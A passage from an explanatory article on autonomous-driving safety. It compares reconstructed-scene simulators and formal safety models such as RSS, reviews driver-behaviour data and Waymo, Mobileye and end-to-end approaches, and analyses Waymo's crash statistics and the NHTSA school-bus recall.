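| Images | UniAD, recorded position | UniAD, 3 m away | VAD, recorded position | VAD, 3 m away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 0.380 | – | 0.202 | – |
| HUGSIM | 0.241 | 0.197 | 0.111 | 0.068 |
| AETHER | 0.265 | 0.242 | 0.170 | 0.149 |

UniAD lost 30% of its accuracy in AETHER and 37% in HUGSIM while the car was still on the recorded path. A camera-based policy may therefore crash in HUGSIM because of the rendering. The planned path was affected less. On average, plans based on AETHER's images differed from plans based on real images by about 0.4 metres, and plans based on HUGSIM's images by about 0.5 metres.

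AETHER also marks each step of a test as trusted or not, so engineers can see whether a collision happened where the images were reliable. Before the test, Li, Zhao and colleagues measure how a network's detection accuracy falls as the car moves sideways from the recorded path. A step is trusted if the car is within the distance at which accuracy holds up and its heading is within 10 degrees of the recording. But this check compares renderings only with other renderings. At 3 metres from the recorded path, UniAD keeps 91% of the accuracy it had on AETHER's images of that path, but only 64% of its accuracy on real images.

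### Grip and brakes

Tyre grip can change the safe following distance more than any other assumption. Koopman and colleagues calculated the gap for two cars travelling at 25 m/s under a range of braking limits. With good grip for both cars, the follower needs about 40 metres. If the follower is on ice and the leader might stop almost instantly, it needs 727 metres. If the leader has poor grip and the follower has excellent brakes, 1.4 metres is enough.

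The car can't tell from a weather report which figure applies, because grip varies even within a lane. In snow, the car ahead may brake on a cleared wheel track while the car behind, slightly to one side, slides on ice. The car would rely partly on prior expectations to choose among the categories of road conditions that Koopman and colleagues propose. For example, it would assume ice when approaching a bridge in near-freezing weather. It might also test its brakes from time to time.

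Simulators have the same problem. The model race car described earlier improved greatly once it practised on the real track, so a policy can lose a lot of performance when the simulated motion is slightly wrong. Grip is probably the easiest mismatch to reduce, because engineers can measure braking and steering on a test track without involving other drivers.

### How often drivers break the assumptions

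Once researchers have written a traffic rule as a formula, they can count how often people break it. *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (2020) did this for recordings of merging traffic in Germany and China, using a safe-distance rule that includes a one-second reaction time. Drivers were too close to the vehicle ahead about 8% of the time in Germany and 4% in China. In both countries, roughly one lane change in four left too little room for the vehicle behind.

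When a driver cuts in like this, the automated car behind has an unsafe gap. Under RSS, the other driver would be at fault, but its safety proof assumes a safe gap at the start, so it does not rule out a crash. Most of these lane changes end harmlessly because drivers rarely brake hard just after moving over. The figures show how often the proof does not apply, which is far more often than people crash.

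American drivers also keep short gaps. Bogdoll, Nekolla and colleagues (2022), in *Quantification of Actual Road User Behavior*, analysed the Waymo Open Motion data, which Waymo's cars recorded in six US cities. Just over half of drivers always kept at least three seconds behind the vehicle ahead. At 30 m/s, three seconds is 90 metres, slightly more than the 83-metre RSS distance in the earlier example. The share is probably lower among drivers who were following someone, because the method counts a driver with nobody close ahead as fully compliant. Drivers kept to speed limits more closely, and few exceeded them by more than a third. This helps set-based prediction, which has to assume a top speed.

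Bogdoll and colleagues also found errors in the data, such as overlapping vehicles. Such errors hardly affect an average, but a designer who sets a limit from the most extreme recorded value may be basing it on a sensor fault.

Short recordings cause the opposite problem. *Extraction of Road Users' Behavior From Realistic Data* (Certad, Tschernuth and Olaverri-Monreal, 2023) followed the IEEE 2846 standard and took the largest values in almost three hours of drone video from a university campus in Aachen. In 328 cases of a car following another vehicle, the vehicle ahead never braked harder than about 2 m/s².

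If a designer used that value as the limit at 50 km/h and kept the other numbers from the earlier RSS example, the corrected formula by Koopman and colleagues would give a safe gap of about 2 metres, compared with 25 metres for a limit of 8 m/s². If the leader then braked at 8 m/s², the follower would hit it within 0.7 seconds at a relative speed of about 6 m/s (22 km/h), even though the proof would still be correct.

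A statistical definition of "reasonably foreseeable" can lead to a similar number. *A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable* (2023) counts an event as reasonably foreseeable only if it occurs at or above a minimum rate. With a threshold of 0.1 per hour, a vehicle ahead that brakes at more than 2.34 m/s² on average is not reasonably foreseeable. A fleet needs a much lower threshold than seems acceptable for one driver, because a fleet that drives 10,000 hours a day could encounter up to a thousand such events daily. A lower threshold requires longer recordings.

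Recordings of calm traffic are also weak tests of a safety filter. *Highway traffic data* (2019) examined highD, a collection of drone recordings from German motorways, and found that only 0.9% of vehicles actively braked and 2.7% slowed at more than 1 m/s². Running a safety filter in such traffic without causing collisions, as in the motorway studies described earlier, shows that the software works but hardly tests its worst-case limits.

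Recordings of real driving are more informative when they include emergencies. *Performance and Safety Evaluation of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety in Freeway Car-Following Scenarios* (2021) tested RSS on 6,146 episodes of real driving in Shanghai, 223 of them safety-critical. *Efficiency performance and safety evaluation of the responsibility-sensitive safety* (2025) used the same driving study, describes RSS as overly conservative, and tests a version with shorter distances. RSS can therefore be too cautious for everyday following and still not guarantee safety when another vehicle cuts in.

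### Driving in reconstructed scenes

Developers often test a planner in *open loop*, where they score the path it plans from recorded moments but the plan never moves the car. In *closed loop*, the plan moves the car and the next images come from its new position, so small errors can build up. In November 2026, *Lao Siji* (Gao, Liu and colleagues) compared the two kinds of test. The paper's planner, also called Lao Siji, came third in a challenge that NVIDIA ran on AlpaSim, its simulator of reconstructed scenes.

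Lao Siji adapts openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system. It learned in AlpaSim by DAgger, like the Gigapixel student, rather than by reinforcement learning. Its teacher used the map to guide it back on course. Gao and colleagues tested it and other planners on 433 AlpaSim scenes held out of training. A run scores zero if the car causes a collision, leaves the road or strays from its route. Otherwise, the score depends on progress. The table gives all scores out of 100. NAVSIM-v2 is the open-loop test.

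| Planner | Trained in AlpaSim | NAVSIM-v2 | AlpaSim | HUGSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WA-JEPA | No | 91.7 | 33.1 | 46.1 |
| DrivoR | No | 90.1 | 34.9 | 32.2 |
| AutoVLA | No | 89.2 | 18.5 | 28.0 |
| Lao Siji | Yes | 88.7 | 90.7 | 46.0 |
| py123d_garage | Yes | 88.6 | 77.4 | 45.7 |
| openpilot | No | 80.5 | 37.7 | 18.2 |

Gao and colleagues conclude that open-loop scores reflect closed-loop driving only weakly. AutoVLA scored slightly higher than Lao Siji in open loop but only about a fifth as high in AlpaSim. AlpaSim favours the two planners that had trained in it, so HUGSIM, where Lao Siji had not trained, is a fairer test. In HUGSIM, the best open-loop planner also came first, though narrowly, but the second-best fell well behind two planners with lower open-loop scores. Gao and colleagues compared only six planners and did not calculate a rank correlation. Their evidence is enough to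 show that a high open-loop score does not prove a planner drives well, but not that the score is useless.

Training in the simulator improved steering far more than braking. A version of Lao Siji trained only on recordings of human driving left the road or its route in 56 scenes and caused a front collision in 15. After simulator training, it left the road or its route in 16 scenes and still caused a front collision in 15. This was partly by design, because the teacher never gave a command to slow down. Instead, a hand-written rule controlled the distance to the vehicle ahead, using openpilot's estimate of its position. Without the rule, front collisions rose from 15 scenes to 76. This is good evidence for putting a simple rule under a learned planner, although the rule can't help if openpilot fails to detect the vehicle.

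The study also shows that a path can look reasonable but fail when a car tries to follow it. When Gao and colleagues passed the planner's path directly to the simulator's controller, the car spun in 32 scenes. The path sometimes required harder braking than the car could deliver, and the controller steered sharply to follow it. Limiting the planned speed and braking prevented every spin.

### Traffic that does not react

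In these AlpaSim tests, other vehicles repeat their recorded movements whatever the car does. If the car stops at a junction and sets off slightly later than the human driver did, the recorded vehicle behind can drive into it. The scoring also ignores traffic lights. When Gao and colleagues made the car stop in the same places as the human driver and for the same length of time, its score did not measurably improve.

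Training a planner for this score would do little to teach it to wait at a red light. Gao and colleagues knew the human driver's timing for 35 front collisions, and in 31 of them their car was ahead of the human, typically by two seconds. They suggest that their rules for keeping up the pace may have contributed.

Li, Zhao and colleagues found that replayed traffic inflates the total number of collisions but leads to an undercount of those the car itself causes. A developer who looked only at the total could spend time investigating false alarms and still underestimate how often the car causes a collision.

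Their simulator lets other road users respond. Vehicles follow their recorded paths until something blocks them, then brake according to the Intelligent Driver Model. For a pedestrian at the kerb, the probability of stepping out during a short time $\Delta t$ is

$$1-e^{-\lambda\Delta t}$$

where $\lambda$ depends on the gap to the nearest approaching vehicle, whether that vehicle is giving way, how long the pedestrian has waited, and whether there is a marked crossing. If $\lambda$ is 0.5 per second, the pedestrian has about a 5% chance of stepping out in the next tenth of a second.

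Li, Zhao and colleagues fitted most of this formula to recorded pedestrians. But the recordings contained few cases of a driver giving way, so they had to assume how strongly pedestrians respond when one does. A policy trained in this simulator to stop for people would have learned partly from that assumption. Reactive traffic is clearly an improvement over replay, but errors in its estimates are harder to notice than the errors in replay.

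### Situations nobody described

Every proof deliberately leaves out some events. Hasuo gives the example of a comet hitting the car ahead and stopping it instantly. An RSS car might then crash, but it would not be responsible. Koopman and colleagues list less exotic cases, such as a boulder falling onto the road, a lorry spilling its load of slime eels, and a vehicle ahead sliding backwards down an icy hill.

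Safety models have an advantage over learned policies with unfamiliar objects, because they don't need to identify an object to avoid it. If the sensors detect a mattress on the motorway, a safety model treats it like any other obstacle. A learned policy's simulated training may not have included a mattress, and nobody can predict what the policy will do. Safety models lose this advantage when an event changes something they treat as fixed. For example, a slippery spill reduces tyre grip, and a safety filter that still assumes good grip will allow speeds that are too high.

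Unknown situations are also hard to find by testing in simulation, because a simulator contains only what somebody put into it. Lambertenghi and colleagues cite evidence that different simulators can give different results for the same driver-assistance system. Disagreement between simulators is therefore a useful warning, but they may all leave out the same situations.

### From simulation to a real car

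Putting a simulation-trained policy in a real car measures the gap directly. Isele and colleagues did this with the left-turn policy described earlier. The car located other vehicles with six lidars and three radars, and a safety filter blocked any turn that might conflict with those vehicles' predicted movements. The filter predicted each vehicle's movement at constant speed, then added 2 metres for detection error and a margin that grew with time.

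They also estimated how often another vehicle might leave its predicted region. With $m$ vehicles and a margin of $\kappa$ standard deviations, the probability is at most

$$\frac{m}{2\kappa^2}$$

In the worked example, the margin is 7.6 standard deviations, which limits the probability to about 0.9% for one vehicle. Reaching one in a million would take about 700 standard deviations, or roughly 2 kilometres at the example's standard deviation of 3 metres. The bound is loose because it assumes very little about the shape of the error distribution. A designer can get a tighter bound by assuming more, but then has to justify the extra assumptions.

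Isele and colleagues recorded no collisions during training in simulation, but they give no results for the turns on the road, so their trial shows that a policy trained in simulation can run on a real car but not how safe it is there. Ma and colleagues drove a full-size car through a junction, but all the other vehicles were virtual. Small-scale cars provide more data, but Lambertenghi and colleagues caution that success with them does not by itself carry over to full-size vehicles. Measuring a low crash rate requires a fleet in regular service.

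### How the two kinds of error differ

If a safety model's limit on other road users' behavior is too narrow, the filter keeps approving actions until someone exceeds the limit, when the gap may already be too short. If the limit is too wide, the car stops or waits needlessly, which passengers notice at once. Engineers can correct either error by changing one number.

Errors in a simulator end up in the weights of a neural network, where nobody can read them. The Tartu policy that drove around the end of a red-light line looked safe by its own simulator's measure, and researchers noticed the habit only when they watched the policy in a different simulator. However, a learned policy does not stop working when an assumption fails. It may still brake for a car that cuts in too closely, because it has trained on such cases, whereas a proof that assumes a safe starting gap no longer applies.

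Widening the limits that a safety model assumes lets it cover more of what happens on real roads, but cars must then keep longer distances. *Analysis of draft EU ADS Performance Requirements* (2021) considers a rule that allows for a racing car braking at four times the force of gravity, which would lengthen the safe distance in the motorway example from 83 to 128 metres. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) defends tuning the limits to what people in each place expect of drivers. That keeps traffic moving, but drivers don't always behave as expected.

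*SafeCast* (2025) instead estimates the limits from how nearby vehicles have been moving. This should make the car less cautious in calm traffic, but it is a poor basis for a worst-case guarantee because a driver who has braked gently for the past minute can still brake at 8 m/s² when a child runs into the road.

A car can also monitor its assumptions as it drives. *Generating Comfortable, Safe and Comprehensible Trajectories for Automated Vehicles in Mixed Traffic* (2018) is an early example, in which the car checks at every update whether other road users are behaving within the expected range and can switch to a cautious fallback plan. CommonRoad's *SPOT* monitors the assumptions behind its set-based prediction, as described earlier, and Koschi, Pek and colleagues extended the approach to pedestrians, who often disregard traffic rules.

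Monitoring works only if the car still has braking capacity in reserve when the alarm comes. Suppose the leader in the motorway example brakes at 10 m/s², although the assumed limit is 8. A follower 83 metres behind that had planned to brake at 4 m/s² can still avoid a crash by braking at 4.4. A follower that had planned to brake at 8 m/s², and so kept only 21 metres, would need 9.8, which may exceed its tyres' grip. Planning for comfortable braking makes RSS distances long, but it also protects against errors in the other limits.

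A car must still act when no safe action is left. Benciolini, Fink and colleagues (2024), in *Safe and Non-Conservative Trajectory Planning for Autonomous Driving*, accept that they cannot guarantee safety once someone behaves unexpectedly. Their planner then chooses the path with the lowest probability of a collision or, in a variant, the lowest expected harm. To do this, the planner needs a probability for each thing the other driver might do next, so in these situations it depends on the same kind of estimate as a simulator.

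In simulation, the usual remedy is to vary conditions at random so that the policy can't rely on any one description being exact. Gigaflow did this with occasionally blind drivers and sudden braking. Gao and colleagues trained their planner partly on recorded scenes with the car's position shifted by up to a metre or its heading turned by a few degrees. Leaving those examples out of the final training lowered the AlpaSim score by 6.3 points, even though the planner still did all its simulator training.

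Random variation covers only the quantities that the designer thought to vary. A wide enough range of grip would include ice, but no amount of randomness in grip, position or reaction time would lead a planner to stop at red lights if the scoring leaves them out.

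## What driverless cars use and how their safety is shown

Measuring a low crash rate takes a fleet in regular service, and Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, now has one. Waymo says its robotaxis had driven 271 million miles in five US metropolitan areas with nobody at the wheel by the end of June 2026. It trains its driving software partly by reinforcement learning in simulation, and a separate component in the car checks each planned path. Mobileye combines self-play with formal safety rules. Tesla and several newer companies are betting that a single large network can take in the sensor data and steer the car.

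### Waymo's driver and its checker

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* describes three programs that the company develops from one large neural network. The Driver plans the car's path, the Simulator generates traffic and sensor readings, and the Critic judges the driving. In an inner loop, the Driver practises in the Simulator and learns from rewards and penalties. In an outer loop, the Critic picks out poor driving in recordings from the fleet, Waymo generates better versions of those moments, and the Driver trains on them. Waymo tests the new version of the Driver in the Simulator before any car receives it. The full-size networks are too big to run in a car, so Waymo uses them to train smaller versions.

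Waymo argues in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (August 2026) that a driver without a good critic risks "grading its own homework". A Critic derived from the same network as the Driver only partly removes this risk. If that network never learned to recognise some hazard, the Driver could mishandle it, the Simulator could leave it out and the Critic could fail to flag the error. Waymo also uses complaints and comments from riders and local communities, which don't depend on the network.

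One part of the car's system merges camera, lidar and radar data into a list of objects, together with learned signals that people can't easily interpret. A slower part, trained with Google's Gemini model, interprets unusual scenes. For instance, if a vehicle ahead is on fire, this part can suggest turning round even if the lane beside the vehicle is clear. Waymo considers such models too slow and too poor at judging space to control the car themselves.

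The *validation layer* is the closest thing in Waymo's design to a safety filter. It checks every path the Driver proposes against physical limits and traffic laws, and acts as a "hard backstop" if a path breaks a limit or risks a collision. Waymo describes the layer as "AI-based" and says it uses reinforcement learning and reasoning inspired by generative AI.

A hard limit of this kind differs from the formal proofs behind RSS and set-based prediction, which rest on stated assumptions about other road users. Waymo gives no such assumptions or theorem in either of its posts. If the checker relies on learned judgements, it can also make mistakes that no written rule would reveal. The layer may work very well, but the evidence has to come from testing, and the posts don't report how often the layer intervenes or lets a bad path through.

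### Self-play under formal rules

Mobileye's *Prof. Amnon Shashua at CES 2026* (2026) describes a training system called Artificial Community Intelligence. Like Gigaflow, it uses self-play and represents traffic as the positions and movements of road users rather than as realistic images. Mobileye places simulated cars, buses and pedestrians on maps of real roads, gives them millions of possible behaviours and makes dangerous situations far more common than in real traffic.

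Mobileye claims it can generate billions of hours of driving overnight. Even one billion hours is about 114,000 years, more than a hundred times what Gigaflow covered in a day on eight graphics processors. A large computing centre could plausibly manage that, though Mobileye doesn't describe the hardware. It also doesn't give collision rates for the policy trained on this driving, so the figure is little evidence of how well the policy drives.

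Mobileye also uses a vision-language model for scenes that need interpretation, and compares it to an adult sitting beside a young driver. The planner receives the model's output as advice, but the model does not choose a path. A faster system, governed by what Mobileye calls formal safety layers, handles every decision that affects safety. The company emphasises that this process uses no generative model.

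Waymo and Mobileye both train a policy in simulation, use a slow model as an adviser and put a safety check underneath. The main difference is in the check. Waymo's uses learning, which might help it judge situations that no formula covers. Mobileye keeps its check simple enough to prove things about, but has to choose the assumptions the proofs rely on. Volkswagen planned to start its first US services with Mobileye's system in 2026, so the system does not yet have a long driverless record to compare with Waymo's.

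### One network from sensors to steering

According to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, Tesla, Wayve and Waabi are developing *end-to-end* systems, in which a neural network turns raw sensor data directly into steering commands. Tesla's system uses only cameras.

A good argument for this design is that an end-to-end network can use any detail in the image that helps it drive. A conventional car first turns the scene into a list of objects and then plans around the list, so its planner never receives details that the list leaves out, such as a pedestrian's glance over the shoulder or the sheen of a wet road. Training an end-to-end network adjusts its vision and its decisions together, so engineers don't have to guess in advance which details matter.

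Waymo concedes much of this. It used to have separate models for detecting pedestrians, tracking cars and reading traffic lights, but says these became impossible to maintain. It now prefers a few large models because they can learn from data what is relevant instead of relying on "brittle human priors". During training, corrections pass through its whole network, as in an end-to-end system. Waymo adds the readable list of objects, which the validation layer can check.

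But like any safety filter, a check that relies on this list can't protect a pedestrian the sensors have missed. Supporters of end-to-end driving can reasonably argue that better perception would prevent more crashes than a better check.

Waymo's rivals can also argue that their approach would save lives. Cars that need neither lidar nor detailed maps could be cheaper and reach new cities sooner. Waymo explains why it doesn't wait for perfect technology by citing a study by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, which found that deploying slightly safer cars early could prevent more harm than waiting years for much safer ones. The same reasoning would support deploying the rivals' cars early, provided they are safer than human drivers.

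Nobody outside these companies can yet check that condition. Waymo publishes its driverless mileage voluntarily, but other companies release very little or none, so there is no crash rate for an end-to-end fleet to compare with Waymo's. Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs Waymo's onboard software, told Axios that the company had tried pure end-to-end systems and that they did not meet its safety standard at the scale it operates. Waymo hasn't published that comparison, and Axios points out that strict standards would benefit a company with a long head start.

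The best public evidence for Waymo's side comes from the AlpaSim tests described earlier, in which Gao and colleagues' learned planner had far more front collisions without its hand-written distance rule. However, that planner was much smaller than anything Tesla or Wayve would use, and a larger network might learn to keep its distance without the rule.

### Three divided by the rate

Any of these companies could in principle settle the matter by driving far enough. Suppose that some kind of failure happens at random, at an average rate of $r$ per mile. The chance of driving $n$ miles without one is $e^{-rn}$. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below $r$, a tester has to drive far enough that this chance is no more than 5%:

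$$e^{-rn}\le 0.05\quad\Longrightarrow\quad n\ \ge\ \frac{\ln 20}{r}\ \approx\ \frac{3}{r}$$

In the RAND report *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) used a US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Dividing three by that rate gives about 275 million miles, all of which would have to be driven without a death.

Passing this test shows only that a fleet is no more deadly than the average human driver, and even a fleet that is safer than people will often fail. Cars that are twice as safe as people have a 22% chance of covering 275 million miles without a death, and cars that are ten times as safe have a 74% chance. After one death, the fleet needs 435 million miles in total to support the same conclusion, and after two it needs 578 million. Measuring the death rate to within 20%, instead of just setting an upper limit on it, would require data on about 96 deaths, which would take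 8.8 billion miles at the human rate.

Waymo's total of 271 million miles is almost the distance in the first calculation, but it doesn't establish how Waymo's death rate compares with the national rate. Waymo groups deaths with serious injuries and doesn't publish a separate comparison, because it considers its mileage too small for a statistically significant result. The national rate also includes motorways and country roads, while Waymo's comparison covers only surface streets in cities.

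Less severe crashes are much easier to study because they are more common. In the areas where Waymo operates, human drivers have 0.21 crashes with a serious injury or death per million miles, so 14 million miles without one would be enough to show that the car has a lower rate. For crashes with any injury, the human rate is 3.77 per million miles, so about 800,000 miles without one would be enough. A large difference between the car and human drivers also takes fewer miles to detect than a small one.

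All of this assumes that the system stays the same. Mobileye's researchers objected in 2017 that every change to the planning software would restart the count, and Waymo changes its software regularly. Its statistics combine all versions since driverless service began. The newsletter Understanding AI reported a total of 96 million miles up to June 2025, so nearly two-thirds of the present total comes from the year after that. Waymo argues that smaller samples give less certain answers and that researchers have long pooled data this way for other safety technologies. That is a sound defence of using the combined data to judge whether the fleet has reduced injuries so far, but a much weaker one for using it to judge whether next month's software is safe.

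### Shorter tests in simulation

Companies therefore want evidence before a new version has driven millions of miles. In 2023, Feng and colleagues used targeted attacks in a simulator to get such evidence sooner. In their motorway test, they trained the attackers and corrected for how rare such attacks are, which cut the driving needed to estimate the crash rate from 47 million miles to about 23,000. They also tried the method on test tracks with a real automated car that responded to simulated traffic.

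That correction depends on a model of ordinary traffic. A simulator can find failures without one, and Waymo mostly describes using its simulator for this purpose. Engineers can take a recorded scene, change the weather or time of day by typing a description, adjust other road users and traffic lights through separate controls, and see how the Driver responds. Waymo doesn't explain in its posts how it converts the results into an expected number of crashes.

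Another approach is to replay human drivers' crashes with the software in place of one driver. Waymo did this with reconstructions of fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who initiated it, and 82% when it replaced the driver who had to respond. The second result is more informative, since software that doesn't speed or drive drunk is almost bound to avoid the mistakes that started these crashes. But replaying human crashes can't test for crashes that only an automated car would cause, and it requires assumptions about how the other driver would have reacted.

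Even Waymo doesn't consider simulation sufficient. In its August post, the company argues that a system matures only when it is solely responsible for the driving, because simulators and human supervisors can hide problems.

### The record over 271 million miles

Waymo compares its crashes with the number that human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places. The table covers driving up to June 2026. The first three columns of figures follow from Waymo's published rates and percentages. The last column is a rough estimate that treats the human rate as exactly known, so it accounts only for chance variation in Waymo's crashes.

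| Type of crash | Expected for human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Injury to a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% | 85–97% |

These reductions are large, and chance can't explain them. They have also held up as the fleet has grown. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), a comparison of the kinds of crash that driverless cars have, cites an earlier Waymo study that found 80% fewer injury crashes after only 7.1 million miles. ArenaEV's *Autonomous EVs outperform human drivers according to Waymo safety data* reports that Carol Flannagan of the University of Michigan considers the mileage sufficient for direct comparisons and thinks similar results in different cities strengthen the conclusion.

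The figures for individual cities need to be read with more care. Waymo lists a 100% reduction in serious-injury crashes in Atlanta, but human drivers would have had only about two over the same distance. A fleet no safer than human drivers would have a 15% chance of avoiding them all.

Waymo's crash figures in this comparison come from reports it must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, under a rule called the Standing General Order. The human figures come from police records, which leave out many minor crashes. Waymo therefore raises the human rate for injury crashes, using an estimate that 32% of them are never reported to the police. For both groups, it counts the vehicles involved rather than the crashes, because a crash between two human drivers would otherwise count only once even though both cars' driving is included.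 It also adjusts the human rate to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, because busy areas have more crashes.

Each adjustment is reasonable, but each affects the result. Without the 32% correction, the expected number of injury crashes would drop to about 700 and the reduction to about 74%. San Francisco accounts for 30% of Waymo's miles but more than half of the expected injury crashes, because the adjusted crash rate for human drivers there is more than three times the rate in Phoenix. If the San Francisco rate were twice as high as it should be, the overall reduction would be about 75%. The size of the reduction is therefore less certain than the intervals indicate, but there is little doubt that Waymo's cars have fewer injury crashes than human drivers would.

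In September 2026, Waymo announced that "at least 841 people" had avoided injury, and called the data "unequivocal". The figure is a central estimate of the difference between expected and actual injury crashes, so "at least" makes it sound more certain than it is. Without the correction for unreported crashes, it would be about 510.

The figure for serious injuries has a different weakness, because Waymo counts such a crash only if a police report confirms how bad the injury was. If Waymo can't get the report in time, it marks the case as unknown. Only three crashes have been confirmed, so two more would lower the reduction from 95% to 91%.

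Critics often say that the average human driver is too low a standard, because the average includes drunk drivers and old cars without modern safety systems. Waymo addressed the point about old cars in a study with the reinsurer Swiss Re covering 25 million miles. Injury claims were 92% lower than for all human drivers and 90% lower than for people driving recent models, so newer cars made little difference. The comparison still includes impaired and distracted drivers, since nobody records how many miles they drive. It is therefore suited to judging whether robotaxis make today's streets safer, but it does not show that they drive better than a sober, attentive person.

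Outside analysts also point out that the cars travel only on city roads that Waymo has already mapped (Quartz, 2026). We therefore can't tell from the record what would happen on an unmapped country road, or in heavy snow, which the five areas hardly ever get.

### Which crashes remain

The reduction varies a lot with the type of crash. Human drivers would have had 404 injury crashes at junctions, while Waymo had 15. For single-vehicle crashes, the numbers were 72 and 2. The reduction was smaller for rear-end crashes, from 169 to 88, and these make up almost half of Waymo's total.

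In most of these crashes, the other driver probably hit the Waymo car. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), an independent study from July 2026, found that Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle ahead 91% less often than human drivers did, but that other drivers ran into Waymo's cars only 40% less often. RSS would predict this pattern, because a car can guarantee its distance from the vehicle ahead, while the distance behind it depends on another driver.

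Understanding AI looked at the 45 most serious crashes over several months in 2025 and judged that the one most clearly Waymo's fault, in which a front wheel came off in Austin, was probably caused by a mechanical failure. This is a good sign for the driving software. However, fault is a narrower test than harm, and Waymo's statistics sensibly include every crash in which its car was hit, whoever was to blame. They leave out crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo car, even if its behaviour contributed, because police data on human drivers also leave out vehicles that made no contact.

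### An outside count

Teoh and two colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that US insurers fund, studied crash reports from July 2021 to December 2024 on cars that can drive themselves, with or without a human supervisor on board. They started from the written description of each incident. The federal database contained 1,692 records, but many were duplicates, and only 736 described a crash on a public road with the automation engaged. The researchers judged that a reasonable person would or might have reported 22% of these crashes to the police if the car had carried no expensive sensors.

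Waymo cars with no human driver were involved in 64 of those crashes over about 50 million miles, 68% fewer per mile than human drivers in the same cities and years. Allowing only for chance variation in the number of Waymo crashes, the reduction could be between about 59% and 75%. The agreement with Waymo is good evidence because Teoh and colleagues classified the crashes themselves, although they had to rely on Waymo for the mileage.

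IIHS's and Waymo's results agree less closely for individual cities. The table compares the reductions in IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) with Waymo's own figures, which cover a longer period.

| City | IIHS, crashes worth reporting to police | Waymo, crashes with any injury |
|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 76% fewer | 71% fewer |
| San Francisco | 35% fewer | 90% fewer |
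| Los Angeles | 71% fewer | 65% fewer |
| Austin | 4% more | 84% fewer |

The Austin result rests on very few miles. The San Francisco result deserves more attention because Waymo has driven a great deal there. The IIHS and Waymo figures for the city may differ partly because they count different crashes, since a car can have many minor collisions and few injuries. They also likely differ because they compare Waymo with different human drivers. The IIHS study used everyone in the wider urban area, including quiet suburbs, while Waymo adjusts for driving mostly on busy streets. The IIHS method probably makes Waymo look worse than it is in San Francisco, and Waymo's method depends on getting the adjustment right, so neither gives a reliable single figure for the city.

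Teoh and colleagues warn that reading crash descriptions by hand will become unworkable as fleets grow. Federal rules require companies to report crashes but not the miles they drive, so the researchers could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo. David Harkey, the president of IIHS, said the cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale", and that the present data would not allow continuous monitoring of a large expansion.

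### Passing stopped school buses

A crash rate can also miss dangerous behaviour. In the United States, drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm, because children may be crossing. In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation after reports of Waymo cars driving past such buses. Schools in Austin documented 19 violations and schools in Atlanta six. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that in one Austin case, the car stopped briefly and then set off while a student was crossing.

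Waymo identified a software fault that could make a car slow or stop for a school bus and then continue. *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations* reports that the recall covered software from the 20 August 2025 release up to, but not including, the 5 November release. If the August release introduced the fault, tens of millions of earlier miles would have contained no trace of it, which illustrates the problem with pooling miles from different software versions.

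Every affected car had the new software by 17 November, and Waymo said it believed its cars now handled these situations better than human drivers. But Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that the Austin school district told NHTSA of five more incidents that month, after the update. The district had asked Waymo to stop operating while students were travelling to and from school. In an email of 24 November, Topka's *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (2025), NHTSA asked whether Waymo had done so or planned to. Waymo filed a formal recall in December for more than 3,000 vehicles.

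On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a *recall query*, an investigation into whether a recall has worked. It covers 2,895 vehicles, about three-quarters of those Waymo owns. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified took place after the fix. NHTSA will also look for the causes of these later incidents. Opening the query does not mean that NHTSA has found the fix inadequate.

Waymo replied that it had received no school-bus citation since March (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo*). This is weaker evidence that a later update solved the problem than a count of violations would be, because a citation requires somebody to record the car and somebody to issue the penalty, and schools are closed for much of the summer.

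The regulator's statement is also hard to interpret. The faulty software was on the road for about three months before the fix, and the period afterwards was several times longer, with a growing fleet. Most of the violations could therefore have come after the fix even if it halved their rate. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) points out that the public can't work out the rate because the total number of incidents is hidden. The statement does show that the behaviour continued after Waymo had declared the fix complete.

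Nobody outside Waymo knows which part of the system is at fault. It could be the recognition of the stop arm, the prediction of when the bus will move, a written rule or a learned decision. Nothing published connects the fault with reinforcement learning. Waymo says that its validation layer checks every path against traffic laws. Passing a stopped school bus breaks one of those laws, so the check either missed these cases or did not cover them properly.

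The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* says that Waymo's recall filing reported no collisions. A car that passes a bus and hits nobody adds nothing to the injury statistics, just as it adds nothing to the cost in a simulator that assigns a cost only to collisions. Waymo's statistics do count crashes like the one in January 2026, when one of its cars struck a child near a school in Santa Monica and caused minor injuries. A fleet would have to pass a great many buses before the effect showed up in its crash rate, and by then children would have been hurt.

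In May 2026, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) described a similar recall. On faster roads, a Waymo car might detect a flooded lane that it could not safely cross, and slow down without stopping. All the affected cars had already received an interim remedy. Better sensors alone would not fix this problem, because the car could respond wrongly even after detecting the hazard.

### What regulators ask for

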